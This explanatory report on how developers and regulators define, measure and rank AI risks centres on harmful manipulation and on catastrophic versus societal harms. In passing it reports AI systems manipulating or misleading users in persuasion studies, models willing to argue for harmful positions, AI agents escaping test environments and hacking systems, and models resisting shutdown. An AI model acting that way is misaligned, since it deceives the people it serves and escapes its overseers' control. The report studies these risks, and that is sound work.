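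AI practice also conflicts with established standards. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood dangers. A safety case can't rule out a danger nobody has thought of, so Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of security about frontier AI. Google requires safety cases at its critical levels, where new dangers are perhaps most likely. Cost–benefit analysis also has limits, as it works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, including many societal harms.

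### Putting numbers on a threat model

Murray and other researchers have proposed a method, summarised by Ziosi and colleagues, for estimating the probabilities that companies leave out. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of events. They estimate what would happen without AI, use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each event, and then combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyberattacks.

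The ransomware example from the first section shows why the uncertainty matters. Instead of single figures, suppose that experts give a range for each input, with these invented numbers:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 5% |
| Loss per success | €30,000 | €80,000 |

Multiplying the low figures gives a yearly loss of €0.9 million, and multiplying the high ones gives €12 million. The result varies 13-fold, although no input varies even threefold.

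If the three inputs are independent, they are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest together. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with values near the middle (on a logarithmic scale) the most likely, the 90% range for the total loss is about €1.5 million to €7 million. But the inputs may well rise together, since a better model could help criminals attack more often, succeed more often and demand more money. In that case the true range is closer to the 13-fold range.

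Even a wide range would help a company decide on safeguards. If the company accepted at most €1 million in expected losses, nearly all of the range would be above its limit. If its limit were €4 million, the estimate wouldn't show whether expected losses exceeded it, and better data on the most uncertain input would be worth paying for. A phrase like "severe scale" can't show which situation the company is in.

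The method suits cyberattacks because criminals already carry them out and victims can count their losses. It suits loss of control and discrimination much less well, for the reasons given in the first section. Ziosi and colleagues also caution that numbers can create false precision, particularly when people use them to compare very different risks.

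## Harmful manipulation, a category that developers and regulators classify differently

Harmful manipulation is hard to measure because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a bad decision may never notice. Developers and regulators disagree about whether it belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Three months later, the EU's code of practice made manipulation one of the four risks that providers must always assess. Google DeepMind added a level for it that September, and OpenAI listed it again in May 2026, but without tiers.

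The disagreement is partly about what the category means. Some definitions mainly describe propaganda campaigns, while others describe a chatbot that manipulates the person using it.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models by comparing them with human persuaders. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model could produce persuasive content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost.

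| Level | The model persuades as well as | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Biased journalism, cheap political campaigning, ordinary scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
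| Critical | Nobody: it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

The invoice fraud from the first section would have been rated Medium, the level that included typical scams and targeted phishing. Under OpenAI's rules, it could release a model only if the model was rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it was rated High or lower. For about sixteen months, persuasive ability alone could therefore have stopped a release.

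### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion when the company removed the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. If they had reached the next level, OpenAI would have had to hold them back. But that level was much higher, comparable to someone who can change a whole country rather than to a newspaper columnist, and OpenAI abolished the Low and Medium ratings for every category at the same time. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid a restriction.

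OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion. It didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but severity seems most likely, because OpenAI's bar for severe harm is so high. A manipulated election could lead to a war or an economic crisis, but only through the later decisions of whoever won. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work.

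OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry body that develops a standard for recording where images and other media come from, and to its support for state legislation on the origin of AI content. Within its own products, it relied on banning political campaigning and lobbying and on investigating influence operations, which are organised, usually covert attempts to sway the public.

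Records of origin can expose a fake photograph, but they are much less useful to someone who believes a chatbot even though she knows it is one.

### What each definition counts

The EU has the broadest definition of harmful manipulation now in force. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines it as enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting.

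Google DeepMind introduced its harmful manipulation level in version 3.0 of its framework, on 22 September 2025, and still calls it exploratory. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the level if Google finds that it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and be reasonably likely to add expected harm on a severe scale.

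OpenAI adopted the EU's phrase "strategic distortion" in May 2026, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI, 2023 | EU code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | Yes | Yes | Only through interaction with the model | Yes |
| Elections | Yes | Yes | If Google identifies them as a high-stakes context | Yes |
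| Individual high-stakes decisions | At the Critical level | Yes, for high-stakes decision-makers | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If a foreign agency used a model to write 100,000 social media posts about an election, that would be a typical case under OpenAI's current definition. It would fit Google's poorly, because the voters would read the posts but never interact with the model. A fraudulent investment service whose chatbot frightens pensioners into moving their savings is close to what Google describes, provided the total harm is severe. It is not an influence operation, and the pensioners are not obviously "high-stakes decision-makers", so it would come under the EU's definition mainly if the service targeted a large population. Two companies could therefore both report that they had assessed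 harmful manipulation when they had assessed different dangers.

Google's definition also covers only misuse, where someone uses the model for a harmful purpose. A companion app that makes lonely users dependent on it because dependent users stay longer is difficult to place in any of the four columns. Other documents cover that harm separately. NIST's 2024 profile puts emotional attachment under "human-AI configuration", and China regulates AI companions directly.

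Several lists of risks have no general category for manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk and Anthropic's four thresholds omit it, and Meta's framework covers only one part of it, large-scale fraud and scams.

### What the experiments found

Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants for its manipulation level (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The results appeared in March 2026. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India.

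The researchers recorded each participant's attitude to a subject, then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group received information without AI, another talked to a model that had a persuasive goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the third talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. In the financial studies, for example, people made simulated investments, and in the health studies they chose between dietary supplements.

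The model used manipulative tactics most often when told to. It was least effective on health. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a company can't assume that a test result on investments holds for medicine or politics. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not match behaviour elsewhere.

Political experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters shifted by around 10 points in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100). These effects are larger than researchers usually find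 for television advertisements.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues to test what makes a model persuasive. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. These are relative figures, so a 51% increase would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual made less difference.

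That result is awkward for the EU's code, because its drafters wanted the compulsory risks to be linked to frontier capabilities, which was one argument for leaving out discrimination. If training and prompts matter more than model size, someone skilled might make a cheap model more persuasive than an expensive one, and manipulation is less closely linked to frontier capabilities than it seems.

Both political studies also make it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. King defines beneficial persuasion as a model using facts to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as a model exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick them. Lin and colleagues found that their models relied mostly on facts and evidence but made some false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.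 A voter who changes her mind because a model confidently gave her partly false statistics has been misled, even if the model never appealed to her fears.

### From an average shift to a threshold

A developer can't determine from any of these figures when a model becomes too dangerous to release. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points, or that one person in ten moved 40 points and nobody else moved. In personal finance, the first result might hardly matter, but with the second, a tenth of users could lose their savings.

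The harm also depends on facts that have nothing to do with the model. Take an invented election with 10 million voters and two candidates. A campaign gets 5% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those people switch sides:

- People reached: 10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000
- Votes switched: 500,000 × 0.03 = 15,000
- Change in the winning margin: 15,000 × 2 = 30,000

The margin changes by twice the number of switched votes because one candidate loses each vote and the other gains it. The chatbot changes the winner if the margin would otherwise have been 20,000 votes but not if it would have been 200,000, even though the model has the same ability in both cases. The estimate also assumes that the effect lasts until polling day and that the other candidate doesn't have a chatbot too.

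Researchers could set a threshold by comparing models with human persuaders, as OpenAI did in 2023. This works reasonably well at the Medium level, because they can give one group an opinion piece and another group a chatbot. It fails at the High level, because nobody can recruit a control group of country-wide change agents. The Critical level also has an ethical problem, because researchers would have to let a model harm people to test directly whether it can make almost anyone act against their own interest. King's colleagues are still working out how to test ethically in more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

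Google's level for manipulation uses the term "severe scale" instead of a numerical cut-off, which leaves Google to decide how a study of dietary supplements relates to harm on that scale. Google has a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN weapons but not for manipulation, so manipulation that did significant but not severe harm would not reach any level in its framework.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

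OpenAI responds to these difficulties by relying mostly on monitoring. In the May 2026 framework, it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three EU risks, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release suit many manipulation risks better than testing before release. The published summary of the framework has no tiers for manipulation. If the full version has none either, OpenAI does not yet meet the EU code's requirement to define them.

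The argument for monitoring is strong for influence operations. A single political post looks harmless, and a campaign manager, a student and a foreign agent might all ask for the same one. The company can tell them apart only when hundreds of linked accounts request thousands of posts. Tests before release can't show who the customers will be or how many people will read what they publish. Manipulation also tends to do its damage more slowly than a cyberattack, which gives the company time to close accounts. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models at its manipulation level, on the similar grounds that the harm would build up more slowly and society could defend itself.

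There isn't always time to respond, though. A company that uncovers a campaign a week after an election can't undo the result. Monitoring also shows what a model wrote, but rarely whether anyone believed it. Monitoring private conversations would mean examining the kind of exchange that users most want to keep to themselves. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor the copies that people run on their own computers, so testing before release is its main chance to find the problem.

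Some aspects of manipulation are also easy to test in advance. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade someone of something clearly harmful. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, almost never refused. All of these models now have successors, but the comparison shows that a new version can be much worse than the previous one in a way that a developer could detect before release.

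Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, one of the risk areas in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its studies with human participants measured how well the model could manipulate people and how often it used manipulative tactics. They did not cover safeguards on forbidden subjects such as terrorism, which Google tests separately. A model's skill at persuasion does not determine whether it will refuse to argue for a particular position.

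Google still tests for manipulation before release. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon spends about eleven pages on whether the model reached the manipulation level, more than on the equivalent questions for CBRN weapons or hacking. Google also brought in independent testers. But the report's evaluations of safeguards against misuse have headings for hacking and CBRN threats and none for manipulation.

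EU officials seem to favour combining monitoring with testing before release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, the AI Office presented usage data as a complement to pre-release evaluations. The discussion was about systemic risks in general, but it gives little support to a company that wants monitoring to replace testing.

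Monitoring and pre-release testing are probably best suited to different meanings of the category. Monitoring is the main defence against propaganda campaigns, because the danger depends on who is using the model and on what scale. Pre-release tests are more useful for a chatbot that manipulates its own user, because researchers can recreate that conversation and compare one version of a model with the next. Even without an agreed threshold, a developer could treat a sharp rise in a model's willingness to manipulate, or in its effectiveness at doing so, as a reason to delay release until it understood the cause.

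## Arguments over ranking catastrophic risk and societal harm

Some researchers and officials want developers and governments to deal with catastrophic risks first. Others want them to give equal weight to the societal harms AI already causes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this division because she thinks gradual harms can add up to a catastrophe.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

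Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, is one of the best-known people to rank catastrophic risk above societal harm. He told CNN that his concerns differed from those of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious" (Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024).

One reason to rank catastrophic risks above societal harms is that some disasters are irreversible. A court can compensate someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, but nobody could reverse human extinction. This supports prioritizing the very worst outcomes. It gives less support to prioritizing everything the lists call catastrophic. A country would recover from a cyberattack that cost $1 billion, though it might be unable to undo a lasting concentration of power.

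Another reason to rank catastrophic risk higher is that society may not get a chance to learn from the first failure. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. When regulators worry that a new drug damages the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. With frontier AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, and the first engineered pandemic could be too large to serve as a lesson. The argument is weaker for dangers that appear in milder forms first. For example, the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and gave developers a warning.

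*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "AI doomsday". Its title refers to a related principle, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the figure is 800, and no available evidence could distinguish between the two probabilities.

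Market incentives to prevent the largest disasters are also weak. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the rest. Smaller harms are easier to take to court. EconoFact describes two cases from 2025. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for allegedly designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. In the other, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. But markets fail to prevent many gradual harms. An applicant rejected by biased software rarely learns of the bias, and a company that encourages people to use its chatbot less will probably lose revenue.

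Finally, laws already cover many everyday harms. The drafters of the EU's code relied partly on this argument, pointing to separate rules for hiring software. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) suggests that legal duties help explain why developers already work on discrimination and hate speech. However, a law doesn't help much if victims can't get redress, which was the complaint of Parliament's human rights committee. Discrimination law also does nothing for people who lose skills because they rely on AI.

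### The case for giving societal harm equal weight

Gebru considers talk of AI as an existential threat a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and thinks it distracts from more important matters. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention. His position counts against the view that warnings about extinction mainly serve technology companies, since he worked for one and argued for focusing on current problems.

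These critics point out that societal harms, such as facial recognition systems misidentifying people, have already happened. Harms that have happened are easier to estimate, but they aren't necessarily larger. Whether a harm has happened also separates the two sides less clearly than it did in 2023, because AI agents have since escaped from test environments and attacked real systems.

Societal harms also fall unevenly. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 article, objects that wealthy parties in the global North treat existential risk as the most important danger and overlook harm in the global South. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was already a problem before chatbots. An average can hide such harm, but it can also hide the uneven effects of a disaster. A pandemic, for instance, would probably kill a larger share of people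 in countries with few hospitals. Uneven harm is therefore a reason to report who would suffer from each listed risk, including the catastrophic ones.

The argument about testing is harder to answer. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content, so a tester who read any single reply would find nothing wrong. Over several weeks, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming them.

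Li and colleagues think such harms get too little attention because they lack a dramatic event, have causes that are hard to separate, and are difficult to measure. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot might be the cause, or the person might have turned to it because they were already lonely. The researchers don't rank these harms above existential threats, and they acknowledge that repeated use can help people. Much of their evidence comes from social media, so it gives good reasons to run longer studies of chatbots but doesn't show what those studies would find.

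### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) formally states the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, corporate messages about future risks, and political attention to future systems. The second is that these effects distract from today's harms.

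Swoboda and colleagues find both premises poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. Even if the warnings attracted money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the critics might reasonably want an assessment from people with less stake in the question.

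Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

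Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

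This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But the participants read a few headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. They didn't have to choose between the two concerns, as a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

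Some institutions have narrowed their focus. The UK's AI Security Institute ruled out a focus on bias, and a later draft of the EU's code dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks. But British ministers justified their decision on grounds of national security and economic growth, so that decision is weak evidence that warnings about extinction caused the narrowing.

### Two research fields that rarely engage with each other

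Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for the same division among researchers. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics and 1,780 papers on AI safety, all published by July 2025. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores placed the 3,536 papers with available full text into four groups:

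| Group | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Engage little with the other field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both fields' concerns without debating the differences | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Debate the differences and look for shared problems | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's approach | 32 |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers, but it can reflect a paper's topic rather than hostility or dismissiveness. A paper on how image classifiers handle noisy data, for example, has little reason to discuss racial injustice. Open conflict was rare in both fields, although ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's approach.

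The scores are somewhat uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so their final scores weren't fully independent of the model's.

The few papers that do engage mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but were less likely to work on methods for reducing it. Only six of them considered whether many AI systems that are safe individually could be dangerous together, for instance because they all share a fault. Studying this requires both fields, since a shared fault could cause either a blackout or widespread discrimination.

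### Lost skills and dependence on chatbots

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety research overlooks two gradual harms: deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI, and addiction to chatbots. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for relevant keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form, but only 10 concerned threats to cognition or mental health, and none was about deskilling.

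They also searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and again found little on either harm. But discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern in these documents from the start. Developers therefore test for some societal harms, even though their frontier safety frameworks don't include them. They seem to neglect harm that appears in the user over time rather than in the model's output.

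The evidence for deskilling is growing, though it isn't conclusive. In one study that Chalkidis and Søgaard describe, doctors who had got used to AI assistance became worse at examining patients' bowels without it. In a study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI assistance understood the code less well. The evidence on dependence is mostly weaker. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, heavier users tended to be lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

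The search may exaggerate the neglect because it left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where researchers would be more likely to publish studies of users, and because keywords can miss papers that use different terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer explanations for the neglect, such as weak commercial incentives, the difficulty of identifying the harm early and the industry's influence on academic research, but they say these rest heavily on their own perception.

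### Can gradual harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the second version with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war.

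A large cyberattack triggers the collapse in this scenario, and such attacks are already on nearly every list of catastrophic risks. Better safeguards against hacking would therefore prevent this particular collapse even if nobody dealt with unemployment or surveillance. Kasirzadeh could reply that something else would sooner or later trigger a collapse in such a fragile society.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her argument. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 is also an example of recovery. The second objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track or predict. She considers this complexity an advantage because it leads to better monitoring. This reply is only partly convincing, since she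 also says that researchers don't yet know which early warning signs to look for.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes the harm worse, even though people who lose their jobs may strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology.

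A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each disruption causes a certain number of further disruptions on average:

- 0.5 further disruptions: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in total
- 0.9 further disruptions: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total
- 1 or more: the total grows without limit

The collapse Kasirzadeh describes requires the number to stay near or above 1 long enough to do lasting damage. Public resistance could lower the number, but Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring because he thinks conflict over AI could itself become a major disruption, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

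His objection doesn't rule out the more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that present harms can make other existential risks worse. Suppose that a severe shock has a 1% chance of occurring each year. If society fails to recover from 1 in 1,000 such shocks, the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100,000. If distrust and weak institutions raise the failure rate to 1 in 100, the chance of collapse rises to 1 in 10,000, although the shocks are no more frequent. Someone who cares only about catastrophe would therefore have a reason to work on misinformation. This reason applies less clearly to harms that have little effect on a society's ability to recover, so it can't replace the moral case for preventing them.

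### What recorded incidents can show

Incident records are a biased guide to priorities because they favour harms that someone can identify and report. The Raine lawsuit is visible because a family went to court over one death. If a chatbot slightly weakened the judgement of a million users, there might be nothing to record. The Tesla verdict would also belong in a database of AI incidents, though it provides no evidence about the risks of foundation models.

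The number of recorded incidents also depends on who is looking for them. For example, the hacks that Anthropic found when it reviewed its old tests would have raised the year's total whether or not models had become more dangerous. Growing use also distorts the totals. If reports double while use triples, the number of reports relative to use falls by a third.

Records provide even less information about the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened. If the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe had been 50% in each of the past four years, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). Four years without a catastrophe are therefore not enough to distinguish a small risk from a fairly large one.

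Incidents are evidence that a particular kind of failure is possible, and repeated reports can show which safeguards fail. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the think tank CSIS proposes that NIST set up an incident database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and CSIS sees the database as the first step towards pricing the risk. Such a database would still miss most discrimination and deskilling unless somebody looked for them.

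### Pricing disasters that have never happened

Terrorism insurers estimate the cost of events for which they have no data. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government pays most of the insured losses from a very large attack. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to do the same for AI.

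In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the crash coordinates and how quickly the cloud service recovers. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) puts the insured losses at $14.6 billion, with 88% in a category of coverage that the act was not designed to handle, a gap the exercise revealed before any real attack did.

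The main limitation is that insurers estimate the attack's severity but not its probability, because the Treasury tells them to assume it has happened. The expected loss from the Virginia attack is $146 million a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 100, but only $1.46 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who wants to rank this risk against another needs to know which is closer. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters also estimate probabilities, and that they work independently of the people who write the scenarios. This would reduce the temptation to defend one's own scenario, but the underwriters would still be guessing. Even the severity estimates have not been tested against a real attack, since the programme has never paid a claim.

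Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit acknowledge that AI disasters could also be much larger than a terrorist attack and could trigger one another across borders. They reply that insurance against terrorism also seemed hopeless in 2001. Political support for the terrorism insurance programme appears to have lasted. By late September 2026, both houses of Congress had approved seven-year extensions, though they disagreed on some thresholds, as Rosanes reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026).

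Trout (2024) proposes that anyone training a model above a certain size pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. The fee would partly correct the weak market incentives for preventing huge disasters. Errors in the estimates would then have serious consequences, because a fee that was ten times too low would give developers little reason for caution.

The method suits sudden events with insured victims, such as a blackout that damages property and interrupts business, because insurers know how to price the losses. The gradual loss of a skill has no specific date or location, and no insurance policy pays for a decline in public trust. Governments would also need to commission long-term studies of users and workers to get comparable evidence on societal harm.

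### Who should decide what is acceptable?

Better estimates wouldn't settle the ranking, because people also have to decide how to compare a death with a lost career, or a certain harm now with a possible one later. Kasirzadeh describes four models of risk governance:

| Model | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative administration | Officials compare measured costs and benefits | Neglects what is hard to quantify |
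| Democratic oversight | The public takes part in open decisions | Can be slow, and participants may lack technical knowledge |
| Central evaluation | A regulator sets the tolerable risk and scores companies or activities | Depends on the regulator's information |
| Company risk management | Companies organise their own assessments | Companies judge risks from which they profit |

Developers' frontier safety frameworks belong to the last model. Developers can reasonably run many of the tests, but it is harder to justify letting them choose how many deaths or how much discrimination the public should tolerate. The Commons trade committee would leave that choice to ministers.

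Public involvement could change which risks are listed. *Particip-AI* (2024) asked ordinary people to imagine future uses of AI and the harms they might cause. When participants considered misuse and unintended consequences, they most often mentioned social and psychological effects (35.3%) and economic impact (32.5%). Few frontier safety frameworks have thresholds for either. But participants gave economic harms relatively low scores for impact, so the harms people mention most aren't necessarily the ones they consider worst. People may also not mention disasters they have never heard of.

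A sensible arrangement would have specialists estimate the probability and severity of harms, including those the public raises, and elected politicians set the limits on acceptable risk. But politicians answer only to their own voters, and a model that a British or American regulator considers acceptable may do most of its damage in a country that had no say in the decision.
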